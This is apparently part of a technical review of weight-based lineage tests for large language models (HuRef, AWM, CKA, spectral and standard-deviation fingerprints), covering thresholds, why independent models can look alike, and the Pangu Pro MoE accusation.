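Multiplying two weight matrices can cancel a change that affects both. If someone rotates the query and key vectors of an attention head by the same matrix *H*, then *Q* becomes *HQ* and *K* becomes *HK*, but

(*HQ*)ᵀ(*HK*) = *Q*ᵀ*H*ᵀ*HK* = *Q*ᵀ*K*

because *H*ᵀ*H* is the identity matrix for any rotation. This product still depends on the order and orientation of the channels. Multiplying by the embedding matrix on both sides cancels that dependence too:

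(*ER*)(*QR*)ᵀ(*KR*)(*ER*)ᵀ = *EQ*ᵀ*KE*ᵀ

Each entry of the result measures how well one token's query vector would match another's key vector if the layer received both tokens' embeddings directly.

HuRef, a 2024 method by some of the researchers who later developed AWM, compares products of weight matrices in which permutations and rotations cancel out. Its main weakness is in detecting models that have had long further training. Zeng and colleagues tested it on ten models with continued pretraining. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of independent pairs, HuRef linked only five to their parents. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, scored within 0.6 standard deviations of the average independent pair. HuRef also missed the link between the pruned Llama 3.2 models and their parent.

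A likely reason is that multiplying matrices compounds the changes to each one. Suppose further training leaves each matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to its original. If the changes are random, the product of four such matrices has a similarity of about 0.7⁴, or 0.24, to the original product.

Thakur and Khoury use a shorter product that involves no embeddings. In an MLP without a gate, *U* maps the channels to the hidden units and *D* maps them back, so *DU* maps channels to channels. Reordering the hidden units does not change *DU*, because (*D*πᵀ)(π*U*) = *DU*. Multiplying a row of *U* by a number and dividing the matching column of *D* by the same number also leaves *DU* unchanged.

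Training tends to give the diagonal entries of *DU* the same sign, usually negative, which makes *DU* partly alike even in independent models. To correct for this, Thakur and Khoury subtract the average diagonal entry, Tr(*DU*)/*d*, from each diagonal entry and call the resulting matrix a centered residual signature. Their score is the cosine similarity between two models' signatures, averaged over layers. In small GPT-2 models, the correction reduced the average similarity of independent pairs from 0.027 to 0.0015. Models distilled from a teacher's outputs scored about as low as independent ones.

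The scores also separated published models well. Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 with its chat version and 0.336 with Code Llama, but at most 0.0004 with seven independent models. However, the signature depends on the channels, and Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating them would destroy the match. They argue that learned normalization gains prevent such a rotation, but folding the gains into the next matrices, as described earlier, removes that obstacle. Reordering the channels would also destroy the match, and the gains do not prevent reordering.

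### AWM and centered kernel alignment

AWM undoes any reordering of the channels before it compares anything else:

1. Keep the embedding rows of the tokens that both vocabularies contain.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every channel (column) of one embedding matrix and every channel of the other, and pair the channels one-to-one to maximize the total size of the similarities, ignoring their signs.
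3. Flip the sign of one channel in each pair whose similarity is negative.
4. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to the first model's query and key matrices.
5. Compare the two models' query matrices, and then their key matrices, layer by layer, and average the results.

If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM first pairs the layers to maximize their total similarity. Zeng and colleagues found that 100 shared tokens were enough for the method to work, and a comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

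The last step must ignore rotations inside the attention heads, so AWM uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two matrices *X*₁ and *X*₂ that have the same number of rows, *m*. For each matrix, it computes the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives the *m*-by-*m* matrices *X*₁*X*₁ᵀ and *X*₂*X*₂ᵀ. It then centers both, so that every row and column averages zero. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the centered matrices, then

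CKA(*X*₁, *X*₂) = Tr(*S*₁*S*₂) / (‖*S*₁‖ ‖*S*₂‖)

Here ‖*S*‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products.

For example, take a matrix with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and rotate each row by 90 degrees to get (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Every row is now perpendicular to its original, so a row-by-row comparison gives a similarity of zero. But the rotation doesn't change the dot products between rows, so the CKA is 1. In AWM, each row holds one channel's weights in the query or key matrix, and rotating a head changes these rows in the same way.

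Ordinary CKA has a bias that would make independent models look related. The diagonal of *X*₁*X*₁ᵀ holds each row's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals raise the score even for unrelated matrices. For two independent random matrices with *m* rows and *n* columns, CKA is close to *n*/(*n* + *m*), or 0.5 if they are square. The unbiased version sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centering to match, so unrelated matrices score about zero on average. With unbiased CKA, fine-tuned models scored on average 356 standard deviations above the independent pairs, compared with 18 for ordinary CKA.

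Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on the same 60 related and 90 independent pairs they used for raw cosine similarity. The related pairs were ten each from fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, upcycling, pruning and the addition of images, video or sound. The independent pairs were all those within a group of ten models with about 7 billion parameters and within a group of ten with about 13 billion. The table compares AWM with HuRef and with REEF, which applies CKA to activations instead of weights. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

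| Method | AUC | Related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% |

REEF gave 96% similarity to Llama 2 13B and OpenLLaMA 13B, which are independent. AWM's highest score for any independent pair was 1.5%.

An AUC of 1 means that every related pair scored higher than every independent pair, but the margin can still be small. Zeng and colleagues report how many standard deviations each related pair is from the average for independent pairs. Llama 3.2 1B and its parent, the lowest-scoring related pair, are 12 standard deviations from that average, which implies a similarity of only about 3.8%. The next-lowest related pair, which involves Llama 3.2 3B, scored about 30%.

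### Singular values

Multiplying a vector by a matrix rotates or reflects it, stretches it along perpendicular axes, and then rotates or reflects it again. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, and the full list of them is its spectrum. Reordering or rotating the matrix's rows or columns leaves the spectrum unchanged, so spectral methods can compare models without first aligning their units or channels.

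Comparing only singular values also discards most of the evidence that two models started from the same initial weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has nearly 17 million entries but only 4,096 singular values. Before training, even these barely distinguish one model from another, because two large matrices of random numbers drawn from the same distribution have nearly the same singular values. The differences between models' singular values therefore come mostly from training, so similar training might also give independent models similar singular values.

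GhostSpec, a method introduced by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, relies on the largest singular values, because earlier research had found that fine-tuning mainly alters the small ones. For each layer, it computes the spectra of *Q*ᵀ*K* and *OV*, so that rotations and rescalings within attention cancel. It then keeps the largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between the two models. An alignment step pairs the layers in order when one model has more of them. The resulting distance *d* becomes a score:

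score = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − τ)))

The constant τ is the distance at which the score is 0.5, and *k* sets how sharply the score changes around it. Wang and colleagues chose τ empirically, so the score depends on their judgement of which distances count as close. Llama 2 7B scored 0.976 with a shuffled copy of itself, 0.953 with Llemma and 0 with Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.503 with OPT-6.7B, an independent model from Meta, so the distance between those two models is almost exactly τ.

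*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar method, SELF, which combines singular values with eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors whose direction it does not change. Replacing a model's normalization gains alters both sets of values in the stored matrices, so neither protects against this change unless the tester first folds the gains into the matrices.

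GhostSpec did much worse when other researchers tested it on different models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, report a score of 0.94 between Llama 2 7B and the first LLaMA 7B, which are independent. A Chinese-language model derived from Llama 2 scored only 0.80, so no threshold could classify both pairs correctly.

### One number per matrix

Zhang and colleagues reduce each spectrum to a single number that describes its shape. Let λ₁ be the largest squared singular value, λ₂ the next largest, and so on, and let *k* be half the number of values. Then

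α = 1 + *k* / (ln(λ₁/λₖ₊₁) + ln(λ₂/λₖ₊₁) + … + ln(λₖ/λₖ₊₁))

A low α means that the largest values are far above the middle ones. The formula uses only ratios, so multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change α. Llama 2 7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so it has 224 α values. For each kind of matrix, Zhang and colleagues compute the rank correlation between two models' α values across the layers, then average the seven correlations.

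These few numbers still reflect some differences between individual layers. Zhang and colleagues used them to find the best in-order matching between the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which left layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model unmatched. Zhu and colleagues had found the same four unmatched layers with their double matching, although that method used activations and compared every hidden unit.

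The score is less clear as evidence about a whole model. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B scored at least 0.97 and six independent models scored between 0.60 and 0.92, but some derived models fell within or below the independent models' range. Three comparisons involving a merged model gave scores between 0.80 and 0.87, and a copy of Llama 2 with 70% of its weights set to zero scored 0.40.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps only eight numbers per model. For each gate matrix, it divides the 128 largest singular values by their sum, so that they add up to 1 like probabilities. The exponential of the entropy of these shares measures how many directions the matrix effectively uses. This number is 128 if all the values are equal and close to 1 if one value dominates. The method then splits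 the layers into eight groups from first to last and averages the results within each group. For two lists of eight numbers, CKA is the squared correlation.

This statistic can also be manipulated directly. He and colleagues altered the gate matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along their four leading directions, changing each matrix by 2% of its norm in total. The altered model's score with Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.65, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 12%. Random changes of the same size hardly affected the score, so ordinary noise would not hide a derived model from this method.

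### Standard deviations and spectral traces

An even simpler statistic measures only how large the weights in each layer are, without using the shape of the spectrum. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compute the standard deviation of all the entries in each query, key, value and output matrix. This gives each model four profiles, with one number per layer in each. They then correlate each profile with the other model's matching profile, after stretching the shorter one by interpolation if the models differ in depth. Their method became widely known when they used it to argue that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from a Qwen model, an accusation discussed in a later section.

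Yoon and colleagues chose attention matrices because upcycling often changes the MLPs, and because gains are easy to manipulate. Known relatives, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Nvidia's fine-tuned version of it, had nearly identical profiles. Most other pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, but correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

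Reordering units or channels does not affect a standard deviation, and multiplying every layer by the same number does not affect a correlation. But someone could double the value matrix and halve the output matrix in layer 5, then use different factors in other layers. The model would behave as before, and its profiles of standard deviations across layers could take almost any shape. GhostSpec uses the product *OV*, which stays the same because the factors cancel.

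Chen and colleagues describe their own statistic, the spectral trace, in terms of singular values:

*t*(*W*) = √Tr(*W*ᵀ*W*)

Tr(*W*ᵀ*W*) is the sum of the squared singular values, but it is also the sum of the squared entries of *W*. The spectral trace is therefore the Frobenius norm under another name, and computing it requires no singular value decomposition. If *W* has *N* entries with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the average squared entry is *s*² + μ², so

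*t*(*W*) = √*N* · √(*s*² + μ²) ≈ √*N* · *s*

The approximation is very good when the mean is close to zero. For example, with *s* = 0.02 and μ = 0.0001, the mean changes the result by about 0.001%. If a matrix has the same shape in every layer, √*N* is constant and cancels out of the correlation. The spectral trace and the standard deviation then give nearly the same profile.

The two methods nevertheless gave very different scores when Chen and colleagues compared them. For two independent models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B, the standard-deviation method gave 0.956 and the trace method 0.360. The statistics are too similar to explain this difference. Part of it may come from the choice of matrices, because the trace method averages over seven kinds, including the three in the MLP, while Yoon and colleagues use only the four in attention.

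### High scores within a model series

Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish three kinds of relationship instead of two, so they compared models from different developers, models of different sizes from one series (such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B), and models that share a pretrained base. They count more than 110 pairs in the experiment, made up of 57 pairs of published models and a copy of each pair with random noise added to the weights. The table gives the trace scores of the published pairs.

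| Relationship | Pairs | Average trace score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different developers | 27 | 0.311 | 0.032 to 0.622 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.650 | 0.451 to 0.930 |
| Shared base | 20 | 0.999 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Pairs of models from the same series scored about twice as high on average as pairs from different developers, although they generally share no weights. The exception is Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which Chen and colleagues class in the same series. Zeng and colleagues treat Mixtral as an upcycled Mistral 7B, and the pair has a high AWM similarity of 0.67. Without that pair, the average trace score within a series is still 0.63. The other nine pairs have AWM similarities of at most 0.084, which suggests that inherited weights do not explain their high trace scores.

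Similar designs and training procedures within a series better explain these scores. They can make the size of the models' weights rise and fall in similar ways from layer to layer, so coarse profiles can match even when the models share no starting weights. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models come from the same developer but differ in architecture and training data. Four comparisons between them averaged 0.479, which is between the average for models from different developers and the average for models in the same series.

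Models in the same series tend to score higher, but the score does not reliably identify a series. The highest score between models from different developers, 0.622 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, is above six of the ten scores within a series. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 for telling these two groups apart. Some scores are also unstable. Adding noise reduced the score for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B from 0.617 to 0.029. This drop is unexpected given the formula, since equal noise in every layer should have little effect on the correlation.

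Chen and colleagues consider sensitivity to a shared series an advantage. They want a measure that orders relationships from distant to close, and they argue that recognizing a model's developer is useful even across different sizes and architectures. They therefore fault AWM for scoring most models of one series as low as unrelated models. For a lineage test, however, these low scores are correct, because models that start from separate random weights are independent, however similar their training. A trace score of 0.65 might help identify who made a model, but it is poor evidence that anyone copied weights.

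### Setting a threshold

A tester needs a threshold to turn a score into a verdict, and researchers choose it in several ways. Thakur and Khoury set it at the highest score among known independent models, which gives the p-value bound of 1/(*n* + 1) described earlier. They point out that *n* must count separately trained models, not comparisons. Ten fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, for example, provide about as much evidence as one.

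Wang and colleagues report each method's best possible F1 score on their 55 pairs. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are related with the share of related pairs that the method flags. Choosing the best threshold for a set of pairs and then reporting results on the same pairs makes a method look better than it is, because the threshold may fit chance features of those pairs.

In tests by He and colleagues, accuracy depended on which pairs of models they compared. In their first 29 pairs, every derived model scored above 0.91 and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23, so any threshold between those scores would have separated the two groups perfectly. In a later test of 120 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 missed 3 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Two lists of eight unrelated random numbers would have a squared correlation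 above 0.9 only about 3 times in 10,000. Independent models evidently resemble each other more often than random lists do, so a tester cannot calculate this threshold's error rate from theory.

Related pairs that are easy to detect can be just as misleading. All 20 derived models in the study by Chen and colleagues had gone through only fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and their standard-deviation profiles had similarity scores of at least 0.997 with those of their bases. No pair from different developers scored above 0.956, so the two groups are easy to separate. But when Zeng and colleagues applied the same kind of profile to harder pairs, it detected only 30% of the models with continued pretraining and 40% of the pruned ones at a false-positive rate of 1%.

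The AWM results show a similar problem in the opposite direction. On the 150 pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested, any threshold between 1.5% and 3.8% separates related from independent models perfectly. Yet Chen and colleagues report an AWM score of 8.4% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they list as sharing a design and training procedure but no base. At any threshold in that range, these two models would count as related. Raising the threshold above 8.4% would avoid this but miss the link between Llama 3.2 1B and its parent.

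A large number of standard deviations above the average for independent pairs cannot be converted into a p-value with the usual tables, which assume a bell curve. AWM's highest score for an independent pair, 1.5%, is about 4 standard deviations above that average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a score that high would occur about once in 30,000 pairs, but this one occurred in a set of 90. The two models were OpenLLaMA 7B and its second version, which come from the same project.

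Zhang and colleagues avoid thresholds by assigning each model to the most similar of several known base models. With eight bases, this method picked the correct one for 126 of 128 derived models. But it always assigns a base, even to a model that descends from none of them. It can therefore help find the most likely parent of a model already known to be derived, but it cannot show that a model is derived.

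Someone who wants to use a score as evidence that a particular model derives from another needs to know how independent models with a similar size, design and training recipe would score. Independent pairs from different developers are easier to find, but a threshold based on them may be too low for models that were trained alike.

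## Why independently trained models can look alike

Networks that recognize images usually develop edge detectors in their first layer, even when different people train them on different photographs. Edges matter in almost every image, so separate training runs produce much the same detectors, but the order of the detectors within the layer varies by chance.

Independently trained language models can look alike because they may share an architecture, a tokenizer, training data or a training recipe. Each of these can raise some similarity scores while leaving others near zero.

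### Shared architecture

Weight matrices with the same shapes are weak evidence that one model derives from another, because developers often reuse a published design. The 21 Llama-type models that Zhu and colleagues tested all have the same architecture but belong to six separately trained families.

An architecture also fixes the role of some layers. The first layer always works on raw embeddings and the last always prepares the final scores, so quantities such as weight size tend to rise and fall at similar depths across models. This is one reason layer profiles match so well within a model series.

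Positions inside an attention head can also have fixed roles. RoPE rotates same-numbered pairs of query and key entries at the same speed in every model with the same settings. Fast pairs suit tracking nearby word order and slow pairs suit matching content over long distances, so independent models may use same-numbered pairs in similar ways. This similarity could look like inheritance in a test that compares query or key entries by position. The architecture assigns no such roles to the hidden units of an MLP.

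### Shared tokenizer

If two models use the same tokenizer and train on similar text, each token appears about as often in one model's training data as in the other's. The embeddings of frequent tokens receive many updates, while those of very rare tokens receive few and tend to end up close together. The embedding matrices of independently trained models therefore share some structure, with roughly the same tokens having long vectors and roughly the same ones lying near one another.

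This distorts statistics based on similarities between tokens. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0) in one model and (0, 3), (0, 2) and (0, 1) in another. Both models have the same dot products between tokens, so their CKA score is 1. But the vectors lie along different channels, and a shared tokenizer does not influence which channels a model uses. MDIR tests how the channels of two models correspond, so a shared vocabulary does not by itself produce a small p-value.

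### Shared training data

The best evidence that data alone can make models alike comes from their predictions rather than their weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest shortly before its final layer. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. They also report a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap between lists for different prompts. That overlap averaged 0.089 for pairs with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for other pairs.

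| Relation | Pairs | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relation | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models trained on identical data, Pythia models of different sizes, resembled each other more than the three fine-tuned models resembled their bases. However, the correction nearly removes this difference, and each group had only three pairs. The fine-tuned models had also changed a lot, because DeepSeek had trained them to reason like its R1 model. Qwen2.5-32B and its Instruct version, a more ordinary fine-tune, scored 0.81.

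The Pythia models also share a developer, a tokenizer and a recipe, so Wu and colleagues looked at other models trained on the same text collection, the Pile. In a comparison of final outputs, the corrected score between Pythia models was 0.43. RWKV, which is not a transformer, also scored 0.43 with them. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from a different organization and uses a different tokenizer and recipe, scored 0.35, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. The order of the training text made no detectable difference.

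*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that models trained on exactly the same data could still be told apart by the text they wrote, in some cases even when only the random seed differed.

Independent models may learn similar hidden units from the same text. Among the tests that use weights or activations, this is mainly a problem for the double matching and MDIR's comparison of hidden units.

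### Shared training recipe

Developers often draw their starting weights from the same distribution. Hugging Face's software, for example, uses a standard deviation of 0.02 by default. During training, the optimizer's updates enlarge the weights and weight decay shrinks them, so their final size depends heavily on the learning rate and the decay setting. Independent models trained with the same recipe can therefore look related in statistics based on the size or spread of the weights, including singular values. Normalization gains usually start at 1, so even independent sets of gains have a cosine similarity close to 1. This misleading similarity figures in one of the accusations discussed in the next section.

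In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading some of these scores can be. They trained small 12-layer models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them further on either children's stories or computer code. The table compares a base model with its descendant and with an independent model that had the same data and further training but a different seed and data order. The layer profile is Yoon and colleagues' standard-deviation method.

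| Design and further training | Compared with the base | Layer profile | REEF | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style, stories | descendant | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.996 |
| Llama-style, stories | independent | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.012 |
| Llama-style, code | descendant | 0.489 | 0.557 | 0.123 |
| Llama-style, code | independent | 0.445 | 0.580 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-style, stories | descendant | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.996 |
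| Qwen-style, stories | independent | 0.913 | 0.199 | 0.039 |
| Qwen-style, code | descendant | 0.999 | 0.313 | 0.976 |
| Qwen-style, code | independent | 0.916 | 0.255 | 0.038 |

Three of the four independent models had layer profiles with a similarity above 0.90 to the base model's, while one descendant scored 0.489, so no threshold could classify all eight models correctly. REEF, which compares activations, also scored one independent model above the matching descendant. HuRef, which compares products of weight matrices, never scored an independent model above 0.04, even though those products compare tokens with tokens and the models shared a tokenizer.

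The layer profiles must have become alike during training, because the Llama-style models' profiles before training had correlations of only −0.34 to 0.15 with their profiles after it. The models shared the same recipe, architecture and data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the effects of the other two.

### Controls with separate random starts

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar control on a larger scale. They trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, Dolma, but drew the starting weights and data order separately for each. They applied four tests at four points in training.

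| Training tokens | Distance, 99 copies | Matching by weights | Matching by activations | Double matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.93 | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.64 | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

The models' predictions were very similar, with a log divergence between −11.81 and −11.03. Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned version, Vicuna 7B v1.5, are less similar by this measure, at −10.87. The weight-based tests still showed nothing remarkable, except perhaps the value of 0.027.

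If all 16 values were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, at least one would be 0.027 or lower about 35% of the time. For the four double-matching values alone, the chance is about 10%. Related models in the earlier experiments gave values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so 0.027 would not lead to an accusation at any sensible threshold.

The double matching test's values fell at every checkpoint, which deserves some attention because it is the only one of the four tests without a proven p-value. Four random numbers come in descending order 1 time in 24, so this could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the two models' units slowly became more alike as they learned from the same text. The models were trained on 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Meta used for Llama 2, so only a longer run could settle the question. For 141 independent pairs of published models, the test's values were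 spread almost evenly, which is reassuring, but the developers of those models did not set out to use identical data and recipes.

Zhang and Goldstein trained four 291-million-parameter models, one for each combination of two seeds and two datasets. One dataset had 12 billion tokens of general web text and the other had 4.6 billion tokens of mathematical text. MDIR linked only the two pairs that shared a seed, even though the models in each pair had trained on different data. It found no significant relation in the other four pairs, including the two that shared a dataset.

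The attention matrices of models with different seeds showed block patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein attribute to similar attention features. RoPE's fixed rotation speeds may also contribute. These patterns did not affect MDIR's result for the embeddings. However, a non-significant result does not show that the rotations were uniformly random, because a trace modestly larger than expected by chance can still be non-significant after the correction for *n*! permutations.

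### Do weights converge on a common subspace?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) conclude from more than 1,200 models that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights and data. The subspace is a small set of directions, 16 in some experiments, whose weighted sums approximately reproduce each model's matrices. This claim seems to threaten all weight-based tests.

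Much of the evidence comes from related models. The 500 Mistral entries are LoRA adapters, small sets of changes trained on top of one fixed Mistral model. The 50 Llama models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Kaushik and colleagues also took about 500 image models from Hugging Face without filtering them, so many of these may share a base too. Fine-tuned copies of one model would have much in common even if independently trained models did not.

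Kaushik and colleagues have much less evidence from models trained from scratch. Nine image networks trained on different datasets averaged 81.0% accuracy, and versions rebuilt from shared directions averaged 77.9%. Twenty models of three-dimensional shapes also kept their quality when rebuilt this way. The researchers say that their theory does not prove universality, which they treat as an empirical claim.

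Even if the claim were true of independent models, it could not invalidate tests based on the order of hidden units. Each column of an up matrix in a Llama 7B model has 11,008 entries, one per hidden unit. If these columns always lay close to the same 16-dimensional subspace, the columns of a model with its units reordered would have to as well, because training was equally likely to produce that model. But no 16-dimensional subspace stays the same under every reordering. The only direction that does is the one in which all units have equal values.

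Independent models could therefore share such a subspace only after their units were matched, much as two image networks can have the same edge detectors in a different order. This similarity would be a problem for tests that align units before comparing them or ignore their order.

### Real dependence without copying

A lineage test can also correctly identify two models as dependent when neither developer took anything from the other. The simplest case is a shared random seed. Hugging Face's training library uses seed 42 by default, so two developers who run the same code on a model of the same shape could start from identical weights.

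Small differences in setup can prevent this coincidence. If the vocabularies differ in size, for example, the embedding matrices use different quantities of random numbers, so the matrices generated afterwards start with different weights. Splitting a large model across processors differently can have the same effect. Accidental sharing is therefore most plausible for small models built with unmodified public code. Nobody seems to have counted how often it happens, but an investigator can check for it by generating untrained models from the usual default seeds and comparing both disputed models with them.

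Tong and colleagues point out that seeds have no clear copyright status. A developer whose model shares only a seed with a rival's model has gained nothing from the rival's data or computing budget.

Developers can also publish starting weights. The Pythia release includes the untrained models, so anyone can begin a new training run from them. Researchers who compare datasets often start every run from the same weights so that only the data differs.

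Reused components are probably more common. Many models that accept images attach a published image encoder to a language model. A comparison of all the weights would link two models that share an encoder, even if their language models were independent.

Borrowed embeddings are harder to interpret. In the tokenizer experiment described earlier, new embeddings took on the channel order of the existing layers. New layers trained around borrowed embeddings would presumably adopt the embeddings' channel order in the same way. A test based on channels might then suggest that one whole model came from the other. The order of the MLPs' hidden units would still be independent, so it is worth testing the MLPs separately.

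### How long a seed stays detectable

Tong and colleagues found that untrained models already predict some tokens more often than others, and that which tokens these are depends on the random seed. When they gave an untrained Llama-style model 10,000 random sequences, its top predictions for 80% of the sequences came from about 20% of its vocabulary.

Their test, SeedPrints, uses this bias in three steps:

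1. Feed the same random vectors to both models and find the output entries with the lowest average values in each.
2. For the entries on both lists, measure whether their values rise and fall on the same inputs in the two models.
3. Compare these correlations with the correlations between sets of pure random numbers.

Training hides most of the bias. In one experiment, the correlation between an untrained model and its trained versions was only about 0.006, but it levelled off above the random baseline. After about 10 billion tokens of training, SeedPrints still linked each of four Llama-style models to its own starting weights, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ when it used the models' final internal vectors. The p-values were even smaller for four Qwen-style models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* also describes the correlations within a lineage as weak but above the baseline.

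Tong and colleagues used SeedPrints to compare trained models with starting weights from other seeds. All the trained models had seen the same data in the same order, but the test found no match at its threshold of 0.01. However, three of the eight values from one version of the test were below 0.04, which is more than chance would usually produce, so random numbers may be a slightly too lenient baseline for real networks.

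The longest SeedPrints test used models derived from Llama 2 7B, which Meta had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna 7B v1.5, 0.0005 for a medical model trained on a further 48 billion tokens, and 0.002 for Code Llama, which was trained on a further 500 billion. These models inherited what Llama 2 had learned as well as its starting weights, so the results do not show that a seed alone remains detectable after that much training.

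Weight decay gives a reason to doubt that a shared seed leaves a lasting resemblance, because it multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step. With an average learning rate of 0.00015, a decay setting of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, which are plausible values for a large model, decay alone shrinks the starting values by a factor of about 1,800. A derived model still resembles its parent because it inherits the functions that the parent's units acquired in training. To resemble each other, two models that share only a seed would have to acquire similar functions in the same units, despite any differences in their data. Experiments by Zhang and Goldstein show that a link can survive 5 to 12 billion tokens of training on different data, but whether it survives trillions is unknown.

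### Protection by proof or by experience

Under its assumptions about training, PERMTEST protects any similarity score that depends on the order of hidden units or channels. It protects against all four shared causes because the shuffled copies have them in common with the original. This applies to Euclidean distance, the single matching tests and a count of matching channels. It could also apply to the centered residual signatures of Thakur and Khoury, because they depend on the order of the channels.

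For scores that ignore this order, the tester has to rely on experience with independent models. This applies to the double matching, AWM, HuRef, singular values and layer profiles. It also applies to MDIR's trace, whose p-values have not been proven valid for trained models.

The double matching, MDIR and HuRef have so far worked better than layer profiles, but the controls with shared training data covered very few models. Deliberately shuffling the weights defeats the tests that have proven false-positive rates, so an investigator who suspects that a model has been disguised has to use a test whose false-positive rate has only been measured.

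## Two public accusations: Pangu Pro MoE and Solar Open

In July 2025, a group of outsiders claimed that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from one of Alibaba's models. In January 2026, the head of a Korean start-up made a similar claim about a competitor's model, Solar Open. Both accusers compared published weights and relied on scores that independent models can also reach. Later comparisons supported the first accusation and contradicted the second.

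### The case against Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on June 30, 2025. Within days, a group called the Honest AGI Community posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues on GitHub, in which they alleged that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The paper lists six authors but no institution apart from the group.

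Their main evidence was that the two models have similar layer profiles, meaning the spread of the attention weights rises and falls in much the same way from layer to layer. The correlation was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, averaging 0.927. The MLP profiles also nearly coincided, while those of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, both from the same developer, clearly differed. Similar MLP profiles would fit upcycling, which usually copies one MLP into several experts.

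Yoon and colleagues' conclusions went well beyond this evidence. They suggested that Huawei had fabricated parts of its technical report, and they wrote that its core contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct", although a correlation between weights cannot show what anyone knew.

It also could not show that Huawei had used Qwen's weights. Yoon and colleagues checked their method on documented derivatives, including an upcycled model, and compared twelve models with one another. But some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, only slightly below the disputed pair. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues later got scores above 0.9 for independent models, as did Tong and colleagues.

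Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values for their correlations, but the usual null hypothesis is that the two lists of numbers are unrelated, which is false for many independent models. A correlation of 0.5 across the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B would have a p-value of about 0.0003, yet 0.5 is in the middle of the range that Yoon and colleagues found for ordinary pairs. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so 48 layers provide less evidence than 48 independent observations would.

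Comparing Pangu's score with the scores of independent models would give a more relevant p-value. The study had ten other models to compare with Qwen2.5-14B. Even if all ten were independent and scored lower than Pangu, the bound of 1/(*n* + 1) described earlier would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

Zhang Xinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, reported that commenters on Chinese forums thought standard deviations were not enough to judge whether two models were similar. The four attention profiles do reduce all of Qwen2.5-14B's attention weights to 192 numbers.

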